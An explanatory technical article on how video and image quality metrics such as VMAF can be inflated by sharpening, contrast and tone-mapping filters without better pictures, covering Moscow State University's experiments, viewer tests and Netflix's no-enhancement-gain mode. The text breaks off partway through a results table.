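# How video and image quality metrics are gamed, and why a higher score can mean no better picture

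## How video quality is scored, and what the scores are used for

A video quality metric is a program that scores a video to predict how viewers would rate it. Streaming services, encoder developers and researchers rely on these metrics because asking people is slow and expensive. The best-known is VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), which Netflix released as open-source software in 2016. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by its developers, calls it a de facto standard for the industry. Some ways of processing a video raise its VMAF score even though viewers see no improvement or a worse picture. Engineers call this hacking or gaming the metric. A developer can game a metric unintentionally by tuning an encoder to it. Metrics for still images have the same weakness.

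### From the original to the screen

A film passes through several steps on its way to a viewer:

original → pre-processing → encoder → decoder → post-processing → screen

The original video's data rate is far too high for a home connection. Before compressing the video, a service may change the picture, for instance by removing noise or sharpening edges (pre-processing). The encoder then compresses the video under a standard such as H.264/AVC, HEVC or AV1, discarding some information. An encoder and its matching decoder together are called a codec. The viewer's device decodes the stream and may alter the picture again (post-processing). For slow connections, the service also shrinks the frames before compression, and the device enlarges them after decoding. Compression leaves blocky patches and ripples around edges, and rescaling removes fine detail.

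A full-reference metric compares the original video, before any pre-processing, with the decoded video at the end of this chain, enlarged to the original's size if necessary and post-processed if the tester wants to count that step. Whatever happens between those two points affects the score. If an encoder has a built-in sharpening filter, the score covers compression and filter together. The Netflix memo *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020) notes that it is hard to separate an encoder from its pre-processing, especially when the encoder is proprietary. Using the filtered video as the reference would remove most of the filter's effect from the comparison, but a tester can't extract that video from a closed product.

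### Asking viewers

Viewer tests are the standard for judging every metric. In the simplest kind, people watch a clip and grade it bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. The average of their grades is the clip's mean opinion score, or MOS.

Netflix used a variant of this method to collect its first VMAF data. In *Toward A Practical Perceptual Video Quality Metric*, Li, Aaron and colleagues (2016) took 34 six-second clips from the Netflix catalogue, added some public clips, and made about 300 H.264 versions at different resolutions and bitrates. Viewers in a mock living room watched each original and then a compressed version, and graded the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("not noticeable"). The researchers combined the grades into a differential mean opinion score, in which the original gets 100.

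In a paired comparison, viewers have the easier task of choosing which of two videos looks better. Antsiferova, Lavrushkin and colleagues (2022), in *Video compression dataset and benchmark of learning-based video-quality metrics*, ran such a test online with 2,486 compressed versions of 36 videos. Each participant judged 12 pairs, two of which had an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded everyone who got those wrong. That left 766,362 answers from nearly 11,000 people. The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into scores by finding the strength *s* of each video that best fits them, where the probability that video A beats video B is *s*<sub>A</sub>/(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). A video with strength 3 should win three votes in four against a video with strength 1. Participants compared only versions of the same source video, so the scores cannot be used to rank different source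 videos against each other.

No service could run either kind of test on every file it produces, and Li and colleagues called manual inspection infeasible at Netflix's scale. Services therefore use metrics to estimate quality.

### PSNR, SSIM and VMAF

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how far the pixels have moved. The program subtracts each pixel of the processed frame from the same pixel of the original, squares the differences and averages them to get the mean squared error (MSE). For ordinary 8-bit video,

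PSNR = 10 · log<sub>10</sub>(255² / MSE) decibels.

An MSE of 65 gives a PSNR of 30 dB, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. PSNR doesn't model human vision, so an error hidden in a busy crowd lowers the score as much as the same error on a smooth surface, but viewers don't judge the two equally. Li and colleagues showed viewers two versions of a crowd scene, with PSNRs of about 31 and 34 dB, and the viewers rated them 82 and 96. Two versions of a fox clip with the same pair of PSNR values got 27 and 58.

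The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two frames, checking whether their average brightness and contrast match and whether light and dark fall in the same places. Identical frames score 1. *ColorVideoVDP* describes SSIM as a combination of hand-crafted statistics that are likely to correlate with people's judgements, without any explicit model of human vision. SSIM is not reliably better than PSNR. Among Netflix's clips, those with an SSIM near 0.90 had ratings ranging from 10 to 100.

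VMAF combines several measurements and lets viewer ratings decide how much each one counts. In the generation that Netflix now calls v0, the measurements are these:

- Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The program computes it at four scales, from fine to coarse.
- The detail-loss metric (DLM) estimates how much detail has gone, and leaves added clutter out of the count.
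- Motion is the average change in brightness from one frame to the next.

Support-vector regression, a machine-learning method that fits a flexible function to examples, maps each frame's six numbers to a predicted rating. The program then pools the frame scores over the clip. VMAF is therefore a learned metric, though people designed its features by hand. Adding contrast can raise both VIF and DLM above their values for an untouched original, which causes much of the trouble with VMAF.

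The program normally cuts scores off at 0 and 100. Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix's VMAF Metric* matches "bad" to about 20 and "excellent" to 100, so a score of 70 lies between fair and good. Moscow State University's page *Netflix VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion)* warns that a score of 100 does not mean the two videos match pixel for pixel. The standard model assumes a 1920×1080 screen viewed from about three screen heights away. Netflix's *VMAF* repository records the release of a new generation, v1, in June 2026. Experiments on VMAF from before that date all concern v0, usually its standard model, v0.6.1 (default VMAF).

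### Metrics made from neural networks

Networks trained to recognise objects in photographs compute many intermediate values, called features. Distances between these features follow human judgements of similarity fairly well. LPIPS runs two images through such a network and adds up the differences between their features at several layers, so a lower value means a closer match. DISTS also uses a recognition network but compares structure and texture separately. It is designed to tolerate resampled texture, so a lawn with different blades of grass but the same general look should still count as close.

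How well these metrics work depends on the task. Mantiuk and colleagues remark that LPIPS became very popular in computer vision despite underwhelming results on image quality data sets. In the benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues, its rank correlation with viewers' judgments was 0.75, compared with 0.94 for VMAF. (A rank correlation of 1 means the metric puts clips in the same order as viewers do, and a value around 0 means the two orders are unrelated.) Developers of neural codecs still use LPIPS and DISTS. *Preserve to Compress* (2026), which presents a codec containing an image-generating network, reports bitrate differences at equal LPIPS scores and at equal DISTS scores.

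No-reference metrics work without an original. They suit videos that people upload from their phones, where no clean version exists. Most current ones are neural networks that learned from rated examples what good and bad pictures look like. The best two in the same benchmark, MDTVSFA and Linearity, reached about 0.93, almost level with VMAF. A program of this kind cannot check whether detail in the picture was ever in the scene. (There is also an in-between category, reduced-reference metrics, which use partial information about the original.)

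### From scores to bitrate savings

Codec developers rarely quote a bare score. They ask how many bits a new encoder saves at the same quality, and the usual answer is the BD-rate, after Gisle Bjøntegaard, who proposed the calculation to a standards group in 2001. Herglotz, Och and colleagues (2023), in *The Bjøntegaard Bible*, set out the steps. The tester encodes a video with both encoders at several settings, often four, and records bitrate and score each time. The program draws a smooth curve through each encoder's points, with the logarithm of the bitrate as a function of the score. It finds the range of scores that both curves cover, averages the gap between the curves over that range, and converts the result back into a percentage:

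BD-rate = 100 · (10<sup>*d*</sup> − 1) %, where *d* is the average of log<sub>10</sub> *R*<sub>new</sub> − log<sub>10</sub> *R*<sub>old</sub>.

In an invented example, the old encoder needs 2,000 kilobits per second for a score of 80 and 4,000 for a score of 90. The new one needs 1,600 and 3,600, which is 20% less at the lower score and 10% less at the higher. With straight lines between the points, the BD-rate is −15.1%. A negative BD-rate is good because it means the new encoder needs fewer bits for the same score.

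Suppose the old encoder stays the same, but a filter in front of it adds three VMAF points at every bitrate without changing the file size or making a difference that viewers care about. A real filter would probably change the file size somewhat. The filtered version scores 83 at 2,000 kilobits per second, while the encoder alone would need about 2,460 to reach that score. The BD-rate is therefore −18.8%, better than the new encoder's, even though the files are no smaller. Converting to bitrate makes a gain of a few points on VMAF's 100-point scale look like a large saving.

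The calculation also introduces errors. Herglotz and colleagues found average errors below half a percentage point in the classic use with PSNR, but up to 5 points in other cases, including comparisons by VMAF and comparisons between different codecs. A claimed saving of 2 or 3% at equal VMAF may therefore mean very little, even when no filter was used.

### Predicting ratings and optimising for them

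People use quality metrics in two ways, which require different evidence. One is to predict how viewers would rate videos made without regard to the metric. The other is to treat the metric as a target and choose or train whatever scores highest.

Monitoring mostly uses a metric to predict picture quality. Netflix, for example, scores streams already in service and reports that its AV1 sessions average 4.3 VMAF points above those in the older AVC format, a figure that TV Technology's *AV1 Open Video Codec Now Powers 30% of Netflix Streaming* repeats. Netflix also uses VMAF to choose how to encode video. Li (2019), in the conference slides *VMAF*, presents a system that searches for the encoding with the best average VMAF at a given bitrate. The slides also cover training, in which a neural codec learns by adjusting itself to improve its score. This requires a gradient, the direction in which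 to change each pixel to raise the score. VMAF did not supply one, so Netflix and the University of Texas at Austin trained a second network to imitate VMAF and used the imitation as the target.

Codec comparison falls somewhere between the two. According to the Netflix repository, the Alliance for Open Media, the group behind AV1, names Netflix's software as the standard tool for computing metrics in its common test conditions. Developers whose encoders face that test have a strong incentive to tune for it. If they do, the score becomes a target, whatever the testers intended. Goodhart's law describes the general hazard that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

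Metric developers usually defend their work with correlations like these, which Li and colleagues published for the first version of VMAF. VQM-VFD is an older learned metric.

| Test clips | PSNR | SSIM | VQM-VFD | VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 0.746 | 0.603 | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| VQEG HD3 | 0.772 | 0.856 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| LIVE Mobile | 0.632 | 0.664 | 0.770 | 0.872 |
| LIVE (compression only) | 0.416 | 0.658 | 0.763 | 0.690 |

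VMAF does well here, but on the LIVE clips it drops to 0.690 and does worse than the older metric. So the figure depends heavily on the clips, even when all the damage is of a familiar kind. Netflix had deliberately limited its own data to compression and rescaling, the only damage in its streams, accepting a less general metric in return for a more accurate one. That was a sensible choice for predicting how Netflix's streams look, but the ratings therefore contain no information about sharpened video.

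Li's memo compares VMAF with and without its credit for added contrast and sharpness, which a Netflix setting can switch off. On two sets of compressed and rescaled clips, both versions correlated equally well with viewers' ratings. Li then sharpened a single uncompressed frame and lifted the cap at 100. The original frame scored 97.4 in both versions, while the sharpened one scored 112.0 with the credit and 85.3 without it. So two versions that match viewers equally well on compressed clips put the same sharpened frame about 15 points above the original and about 12 points below it. More tests on compressed clips could not show which score is more accurate, because that requires showing sharpened clips to people.

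Optimisation makes this worse because it steers towards cases where the score and the ratings disagree. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) reports an extreme example. The researchers used VMAF's gradients to adjust an image to maximise its score. Theеimage reached 100, but they describe its quality as "drastically poor". An ordinary encoder would be very unlikely to produce such an image, so a test on ordinary encoder output would almost certainly have missed it.

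### Fidelity and a pleasing picture

Viewers like some of the filters that raise VMAF, so not every such filter is a cheat. Fidelity means closeness to the original, but viewers can find a less faithful picture more pleasing. The Broadcast Knowledge, a trade site, gives the example of noisy footage, where some viewers prefer a cleaner version even though it has lost detail. This is a problem for feature films, where the "noise" may be film grain that the director wanted.

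The wording of a viewer test affects whether it measures how close a video is to the original or how good it looks. In Netflix's 2016 testing, viewers graded damage relative to the original, and the top mark was "not noticeable", so they had no way to record that a clip looked better than its source. In a paired comparison where viewers pick the video that looks best, they can choose the processed version.

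Viewers sometimes prefer a picture that departs from the original. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) reports a viewer comparison of filters that raise VMAF. Most of them left the picture looking the same or worse, but viewers ranked tone mapping first, even though it redistributes light and dark across the frame. The researchers concluded that people tend to pick the more beautiful picture, and that a comparison should also check similarity to the source.

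Li similarly argues that enhancement can improve a picture for viewers when applied properly, but that VMAF tends to overestimate the quality of over-enhanced video. A five-point gain after sharpening might therefore reflect a real improvement, a small improvement that VMAF exaggerates, or no improvement. The score alone doesn't show which, so a charge of gaming needs evidence from viewers. In codec comparisons, a tester may want to exclude even a filter that viewers love, because a service could put the same filter in front of any rival encoder.

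## Sharpening and contrast filters that raise VMAF: the Moscow State University experiments

Some of the filters that raise VMAF are standard in photo editors. A video group at Moscow State University (MSU) tested such filters on four videos in 2019 and on 618 in 2021. The group also runs a yearly codec comparison, whose readers had been asking for VMAF scores. In *Состязательные атаки на метрики качества и прекрасные нейросетевые артефакты ближайшего будущего* (slides on attacks against quality metrics), the group's head, Vatolin, recalls that his team added VMAF to the comparison's leaderboard in 2018 and immediately detected an attack on the metric.

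### What the filters do to pixels

All five operations in these experiments change brightness values, which in 8-bit video run from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

An unsharp mask, despite its name, sharpens. The program makes a blurred copy of the frame, subtracts it from the frame, and adds the difference back. scikit-image's *Unsharp masking*, a documentation page for the open-source library that the MSU group used in 2019, gives the formula:

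enhanced = original + amount × (original − blurred)

In this example, a row of four pixels crosses an edge, and the values at each end continue beyond the row. The blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours, and the sharpening amount is 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Blurred | 100 | 116.7 | 133.3 | 150 |
| Original − blurred | 0 | −16.7 | +16.7 | 0 |
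| Enhanced | 100 | 83.3 | 166.7 | 150 |

The step at the edge grows from 50 to about 83. The filter adds a darker rim on the dark side and a brighter one on the bright side, which makes the edge look crisper and, at high amounts, gives it a halo. It can't bring back lost detail, because where compression has flattened a texture completely, the frame and its blurred copy are identical and there is no difference to add. The other setting, the radius, controls the width of the blur. With a wide blur, the filter compares each pixel with the average of a large neighbourhood, so the result is closer to a contrast boost over whole regions than to a sharpened outline.

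Histogram equalisation spreads out brightness values by replacing each one with its rank, so a pixel at least as bright as 30% of the frame ends up 30% of the way from black to white. In a misty landscape, where most pixels may lie between 100 and 150, this stretches that narrow band over nearly the whole range. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) is a local variant that works region by region and brings out contrast that a single rule for the whole frame would miss. In a patch of plain sky, full equalisation would turn faint noise into heavy grain, so CLAHE has a clip limit, which caps how far it can pull similar values apart.

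Gamma correction bends the brightness scale while leaving black and white where they are:

new value = 255 × (old value / 255)<sup>γ</sup>

With γ = 0.8 a pixel of 100 rises to about 121, and with γ = 1.2 it falls to about 83.

Tone mapping comes from photography of scenes with more contrast than a screen can show, such as a dark room with a sunlit window. *Adaptive Logarithmic Mapping For Displaying High Contrast Scenes*, by Drago, Myszkowski and colleagues (2003), describes the version most relevant here, which compresses brightness on a logarithmic scale to imitate the eye's response to light. The method is global, meaning that it applies the same function to every pixel, and a "bias" parameter controls that function, according to OpenCV's *Class cv::TonemapDrago*. Ordinary video already fits the screen's contrast range, so tone mapping only redistributes its light and dark.

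### The 2019 study: four videos

Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, used four Full HD videos: a time-lapse of a bay, a running crowd, a red kayak and a boxer's speed bag. They filtered each video, compressed it with the H.264 encoder x264 at 3 megabits per second, and compared the result with the unfiltered original. Filtering after compression instead of before it did not significantly change the outcome.

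The researchers searched for filter settings with a genetic algorithm, which tries a batch of settings, keeps the best, and makes new ones by recombining and slightly altering them. They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that handles several goals at once, to look for settings that raised VMAF without lowering SSIM. They ran the search separately for each video.

On the bay time-lapse, an unsharp mask with an amount of only 0.18 raised VMAF from 68.2 to 72.0, while SSIM went from 0.879 to 0.878. (In the worked example above, that amount would widen the step from 50 to 56.) Histogram equalisation raised the same video's VMAF to 74 but lowered its SSIM from 0.88 to 0.86. On the running crowd, unsharp masking gained nothing, and equalisation raised VMAF from 51.0 to 53.1 while SSIM fell from 0.715 to 0.712. For the kayak and the speed bag, Zvezdakova and colleagues report clear gains from very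 weak unsharp masks with a wide radius. They concluded that a developer can raise VMAF without lowering SSIM on low-contrast video, and with a small drop in SSIM on high-contrast video.

Their "histogram equalisation" was probably CLAHE, because the settings they list include a kernel size and a clip limit, which in scikit-image belong to the CLAHE function. Their clip limit for the crowd, about 0.004, is less than half the library's default, so they applied the filter gently. CLAHE produced much larger gains two years later.

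The study had no viewer test. The researchers interleaved squares of the frame before and after filtering in a chessboard pattern, and judged by eye that the two versions looked almost equivalent. The steady SSIM is weaker evidence of this than it may seem, because they had searched for settings that kept SSIM steady, and such a search will also find changes that SSIM misses. The bay and kayak videos were shot in flat colours, and such footage normally goes to a colourist before release, so some extra contrast may have improved them.

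Zvezdakova and colleagues show that a codec developer could gain two to six VMAF points, at least on some videos, by applying a standard filter that barely alters the picture. A gain of that size would be useful in a codec comparison. They also argue that a full-reference metric can be cheated whenever some transformation of a compressed video raises its score. This claim is too strong, because a filter that undoes some of the blur from compression can bring a picture closer to its original, and a sound metric ought to register the improvement.

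### Jan Ozer's reproduction

Jan Ozer, a consultant and journalist who writes about video compression, reached the same result while reviewing a commercial pre-processor. He noticed that some processed frames had more contrast than the originals, wondered whether contrast alone could raise VMAF, and found the MSU paper through a web search. For Streaming Media's *iSize BitSave Video Preprocessing*, he built his own version with two standard filters in the free program FFmpeg, one for contrast and one for unsharp masking, and varied the contrast.

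| Contrast setting | Basketball: VMAF | Basketball: SSIM | Football: VMAF | Football: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 74.27 | 0.907 | 72.65 | 0.906 |
| 1.05 | 78.03 | 0.894 | 76.23 | 0.901 |
| 1.075 | 79.36 | 0.880 | 77.77 | 0.897 |
| 1.1 | 80.95 | 0.853 | 78.79 | 0.892 |
| 1.25 | 85.93 | 0.672 | 86.87 | 0.858 |

At the strongest setting, VMAF rose by about 12 points on the basketball clip and 14 on the football clip. Ozer wrote in Streaming Learning Center's *VMAF is Hackable* that a gap of 6 points should correspond to one just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects half the time. By that measure, both clips should have looked clearly better, but Ozer found the picture darker than any producer would accept. The smaller gains are harder to interpret because the unfiltered clips had no sharpening either, so some of the first 4 points may come from the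 unsharp mask rather than the contrast change.

He could not keep SSIM constant as the MSU group had, which is unsurprising because he tuned by hand, while the group used an algorithm that measured SSIM throughout.

Ozer then lowered the contrast setting to 1.015, which he hoped any producer could use safely, and tested it on 17 clips of about 20 seconds each. VMAF rose again and PSNR and SSIM fell, yet most of the clips looked better to him, though the filters darkened some. He acknowledged that he had a stake in his own filters. A reader of Streaming Learning Center objected that if contrast makes people like a video more, a metric that predicts their ratings should rise, so the increase isn't a hack. The reader proposed a crowdsourced survey to settle the question. Ozer conceded the point for mild settings, but pointed to cases where the picture got visibly worse as the score rose. He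 said the review had lacked the time and budget for a viewer test.

He also suggested a way to check a pre-processor. The evaluator compresses a video heavily enough to cause visible damage, then does so again at the same settings with the pre-processor applied first. If the damage disappears, the pre-processor has helped compression. If the damage remains and only the contrast has improved, the higher VMAF score may be the result of hacking.

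### The 2021 study: 618 videos

Maksim Siniukov and Anastasia Antsiferova of the MSU group first ran a trial on 74 videos. Their Russian conference abstract, *Уязвимость NETFLIX VMAF no enchantment gain к резкостным и контрастным преобразованиям* (Синюков and Анциферова, 2021), reports a 27% gain in VMAF with a considerable loss of visual quality. For the main study, *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, they and two colleagues collected 618 Full HD videos, including professional footage, users' own recordings and computer graphics.

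In the basic experiment, the researchers filtered a video without compressing it, computed VMAF against the original, and compared the result with the score the original gets against itself, usually around 100. They tried plain histogram equalisation, CLAHE, four kinds of tone mapping, unsharp masking, several contrast curves (including gamma correction), and gamma correction combined with unsharp masking. They also trained a small filter. Because they could not get a gradient from VMAF, they changed each of the filter's weights slightly in turn and recomputed the score to find which direction raised it.

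For filters with settings, another genetic algorithm searched for the best values. It keeps a fixed number of candidate settings, generates variants of them, and selects the best from the old and new candidates combined. To save computing time, the researchers used only the first ten frames of each video. If a filter did not raise a video's score, they kept the unfiltered video and recorded a gain of zero.

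CLAHE raised VMAF the most, with a median gain of 50.2%. A quarter of the videos gained more than 86.8%, and the largest gain was 218.8%. Plain histogram equalisation has no settings to tune, but a quarter of the videos still gained more than 37.9% from it.

These numbers are the largest gains a search found for each video, with failures counted as zero. A developer who applied one fixed filter to every video would gain less, and would lose points on some. But an encoder could run such a search itself, and the result for plain equalisation suggests that large gains are possible without a search.

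Codec testers score compressed video, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the HEVC encoder x265 at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 megabits per second. They kept the settings tuned on ten frames and lengthened the clips to 300 frames. In the videos for which they show results, the gain remained after compression and was generally larger at higher bitrates. One likely reason is that at low bitrates the encoder discards some of the contrast and edge detail that the filter added.

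The researchers revised their preprint in August 2021. The conference version of *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* still reports a maximum gain of 218.8% for default VMAF, but the maximum for NEG mode, which Netflix made to counter this kind of filter, is 21.9% instead of 23.6%.

### Percent, points and the cap at 100

VMAF is usually capped at 100, which would make a gain of 218.8% over an untouched original impossible, so the group must have switched the cap off, as Li did for the sharpened frame. Vatolin shows a frame from a related experiment with a neural network, whose score rises from 97.4 to 160.4. With the cap on, the uncompressed CLAHE videos would have scored about 100 both before and after the filter was applied.

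The cap also changes how to read the x265 results. If a clip at 10 megabits per second scores 95 without a filter, filtering can add at most 5 points to its capped score, while a clip that scores 70 can gain up to 30. Cheating would therefore probably raise capped scores most at low and middle bitrates, even though the uncapped gains are larger at high ones.

It is not always clear whether the group means percent or points. For uncompressed video this hardly matters, because 50% of a score near 100 is about 50 points. For compressed video it does. Синюков and Анциферова describe a rise in the NEG score from 58.12 to 81.71 as 23.43%. The difference is 23.59 points, while the relative increase would be about 41%, so their "percent" evidently means points, give or take a small slip. A figure caption in the longer paper likewise defines the gain as the difference between two scores. The table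 of gains for the viewer test has no unit at all, and points are the most plausible reading:

| Video | Gamma + unsharp mask | Unsharp mask | Drago's tone mapping | CLAHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along | 11.39 | 7.92 | 19.69 | 41.62 |
| Beach | 18.41 | 18.40 | 16.02 | 34.27 |
| Body | 5.60 | 5.60 | 20.84 | 45.83 |
| Building | 64.90 | 65.03 | 28.13 | 52.83 |
| Castle | 22.17 | 22.22 | 24.21 | 42.63 |
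| Ocean | 85.22 | 85.22 | 107.09 | 191.30 |
| Average | 34.62 | 34.07 | 36.00 | 68.08 |

The paper lists the average for tone mapping as 37.00, but its rows average 36.00. One clip, Ocean, raises every average. Without it, the average gain is about 43 for CLAHE and between 22 and 24 for the other three.

### What viewers chose

The researchers picked these six videos to differ in detail, motion and brightness. Each came in six versions: the original, the four in the table, and one with gamma correction alone. Through the crowdsourcing service Subjectify.us, 114 people were shown pairs of versions and chose the one with better quality. The researchers threw out the votes of anyone who failed control questions with an obvious answer. They collected 1,584 answers and used the Bradley–Terry model to rank the versions.

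In direct comparisons with a filtered version, the original won 58.3% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that the versions were "for the most part visually indistinguishable", although the filters had raised VMAF by 46% on average.

Six versions make 15 pairs, 5 of which include the original. Assuming the service showed all pairs equally often, the 58.3% is based on about 528 of the 1,584 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the true figure is probably between 54% and 63%. Guessing would give 50%, so viewers did prefer the originals, by a modest margin.

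But the answers were not fully independent, because each person gave four or five of the 528, and someone who dislikes strong contrast will dislike it every time. If everyone's later answers had repeated their first, there would be only 114 independent votes. The margin of error would then grow to about 9 points, and the range would just include 50%. People's answers surely varied more than that, so a slight preference for the originals is still the best interpretation. That preference may not hold for other videos, since the test used only six.

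The test was not designed to measure whether people could see a difference. If one in six answers came from someone who noticed the filter and disliked it, and the rest were random guesses, the original would win about 58% of the time. It would also win 58% of the time if everyone clearly saw the difference and 58% of them preferred the original. To separate these cases, the researchers would have had to ask whether the two pictures looked the same.

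Other findings in the paper suggest that the differences were visible. The researchers write that the picture got worse in most cases where VMAF rose by more than 50%, and they print frames to illustrate this. CLAHE raised VMAF by more than 50% on two of the six test videos. The 58.3% is also an average over five filters that viewers rated differently. They ranked Drago's tone mapping highest, above the original, and the combination of gamma correction and unsharp masking lowest. Ratings for a filter that people liked and one that they disliked can average out to nearly a tie with the original, even if everyone could easily tell both filtered versions from it.

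Some places in the ranking are less reliable than others. On five of the six videos, the combination and the unsharp mask alone gained almost exactly the same number of points, which suggests that the search had left gamma nearly neutral and that the two pictures were close to identical. Viewers would have had little reason to rank one below the other. The paper also refers to pairs of images. If participants saw stills, they could not have noticed flicker, which a filter that adjusts each frame separately can cause.

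### A filter that viewers liked

Viewers liked tone mapping best, so not every VMAF gain from these filters is meaningless, but VMAF is still a poor guide to choosing a filter. Tone mapping and the combination of gamma correction and unsharp masking raised the score by nearly the same amount on average, 36.0 and 34.6 points, but viewers ranked tone mapping first and the combination last. CLAHE gained almost twice as much as tone mapping and still ranked below it. A developer who picked the filter with the highest VMAF for each video would never have chosen tone mapping, because CLAHE scored highest on five of the six videos and an unsharp mask scored highest on the other, Building.

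The size of the gain is also doubtful. By Ozer's rule that 6 VMAF points equal one just noticeable difference, a 36-point gain would put the clip six such differences above the untouched original. The rule may not hold above 100, because no rated clips in that range could have been used to train the model, and nothing in the viewer test suggests a lead that large. Tone mapping's first place in that test also needs confirmation. If the pairs were evenly spread, only about 106 answers compared it directly with the original, which gives a margin of error of 9 to 10 percentage points before allowing for people who answered several times.

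## Netflix's no-enhancement-gain mode: why VMAF rewarded contrast and how the reward was removed

In July 2020, a year after the first MSU study, Netflix released a version of VMAF's standard model that gives no credit for added contrast or sharpness. Engineers call this version, vmaf_v0.6.1neg, NEG mode, short for "no enhancement gain". In the memo explaining the release, Li traces the credit to two of VMAF's features, VIF and DLM, and shows how he capped both. Li had a use for such a version himself, since codec developers need to know how much of a gain comes from compression. On the podcast The VideoVerse, he described leading a team that maintains VMAF and contributes to AV2, the planned successor to AV1.

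### How added contrast raises VIF

VIF treats everything that happens to a video as a noisy channel between the original and the viewer. Take a small patch of the original with pixel values *C*, and the same patch in the processed frame with values *D*. Leaving average brightness aside, the program fits a straight line that predicts one from the other:

*D* = *g* · *C* + *V*

The slope *g* is the gain, and *V* is whatever the line fails to explain, which VIF treats as noise. Both follow from the variances of the two patches and their covariance σ<sub>CD</sub>:

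*g* = σ<sub>CD</sub> / σ<sub>C</sub>²

σ<sub>V</sub>² = σ<sub>D</sub>² − *g* · σ<sub>CD</sub>

Compression and rescaling smooth a patch, so *g* falls below 1, and coding errors add to *V*. A contrast filter raises *g*: if it multiplies every pixel by 1.5, the line fits perfectly, with *g* = 1.5 and no noise.

The eye and brain add some noise of their own, with variance σ<sub>N</sub>². VIF compares the information that a viewer could get from the processed frame with the information available from the original. Writing *S* for the variance of the original patch, the formula for one of the four scales is

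VIF = Σ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *g*²*S* / (σ<sub>V</sub>² + σ<sub>N</sub>²)) / Σ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S* / σ<sub>N</sub>²)

where both sums run over all patches. An untouched copy has *g* = 1 and σ<sub>V</sub>² = 0, so the two sums are equal and VIF is 1. Ordinary compression gives a value below 1. Nothing in the formula stops *g* from going above 1, though.

Suppose a patch has a variance of 10 and the visual noise is 2. The original contributes log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 10/2) = 2.585. A filter that multiplies the contrast by 1.5 multiplies the variance by 1.5², to 22.5, so the filtered patch contributes log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 22.5/2) = 3.615. The ratio is 1.40. By this arithmetic, the viewer gets 40% more information about the scene from the filtered patch than from the original. That is partly reasonable, because faint texture does become easier to see at higher contrast, but the ratio makes no sense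 as a measure of closeness to the original.

### The one-degree rule in the detail-loss metric

DLM starts with a wavelet transform, which turns the frame into a large set of coefficients. Each one gives the strength of the detail at one place, at one of four scales and in one of three directions (vertical, horizontal or diagonal). The program takes each coefficient *T* of the processed frame and the matching coefficient *O* of the original, and splits *T* into a restored part *R*, which could be surviving original detail, and an additive impairment *A*, which is clutter:

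*T* = *R* + *A*, with *R* = clip<sub>[0,1]</sub>(*T*/*O*) · *O*

The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. For an original coefficient of 20 it works out like this:

| Processed *T* | *T*/*O* | Restored *R* | Impairment *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 15 | 0 |
| 26 | 1.30 | 20 | 6 |
| −5 | −0.25 | 0 | −5 |

Under this rule the restored part never exceeds the original, and any surplus counts as clutter, so a sharpening filter could gain nothing. But DLM makes an exception for contrast enhancement. To detect it, the program computes an angle, ψ, at each place and scale by taking the arctangent of the vertical coefficient divided by the horizontal one. If ψ differs by less than one degree between the original and the processed frame, the program sets *R* = *T*, and the whole coefficient counts as restored detail.

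A contrast change scales the coefficients in both directions by the same factor, while coding errors usually don't. Coefficients of 20 and 10 in the original give an angle of 63.4°. Multiplied by 1.3, they become 26 and 13, the angle stays the same, and the exception applies. If compression turned them into 26 and 10 instead, the angle would be 69.0° and the surplus 6 would still count as clutter. Sharpening and histogram equalisation change contrast by different amounts in different parts of the frame, but within a small area they act much like multiplication by a single factor, so they can satisfy the rule too.

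The final feature compares the restored coefficients with the original ones:

DLM = Σ (Σ CM(CSF(*R*))³)<sup>1/3</sup> / Σ (Σ CSF(*O*)³)<sup>1/3</sup>

The inner sums run over positions in the central part of the frame, and the outer sums run over scales and directions. CSF weights each coefficient by how sensitive the eye is to detail of that size, and CM accounts for masking, in which one pattern hides another. When the exception applies, |*R*| can exceed |*O*| and DLM can exceed 1. The cube also gives most of the weight to the strongest coefficients, which tend to lie on edges, where an unsharp mask increases contrast.

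### The two caps

For VIF, Li put an upper limit on the gain of every patch:

*g* → min(*g*, EGL<sub>VIF</sub>)

NEG mode sets the enhancement gain limit (EGL) to 1.0. In the example above, this lowers *g* from 1.5 to 1 and the ratio from 1.40 to exactly 1.

For DLM, he changed what happens when the one-degree rule applies. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the restored value under the ordinary clipping rule, the new value is

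*R* = min(*R*<sub>0</sub> · EGL<sub>DLM</sub>, *T*) when *R*<sub>0</sub> > 0

*R* = max(*R*<sub>0</sub> · EGL<sub>DLM</sub>, *T*) when *R*<sub>0</sub> < 0

For the coefficient that grew from 20 to 26, a limit of 1.0 gives 20, so the enhancement adds nothing to the score. A limit of 1.2 gives 24, and a very large limit gives 26, as before. A tester can therefore count part of an enhancement, though Li shows results only for limits of 1.0. The limits can also be set on the command line, so they work with VMAF models other than the standard one.

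Both caps apply at each location in the picture, so extra contrast in one area can't offset a loss in another. If Li had only capped each feature's final value at 1, an encoder could still have blurred the background and made up for the lost score by oversharpening a face.

### One frame of a newsreader

Li sharpened the first frame of Akiyo, a small test clip of a newsreader, with an unsharp mask (radius 1, amount 1). Separately, he applied histogram equalisation with a clip limit of 0.005. The function he links to is scikit-image's CLAHE. The scores are uncapped.

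| | Original | Sharpened, default | Sharpened, NEG | Equalised, default | Equalised, NEG |
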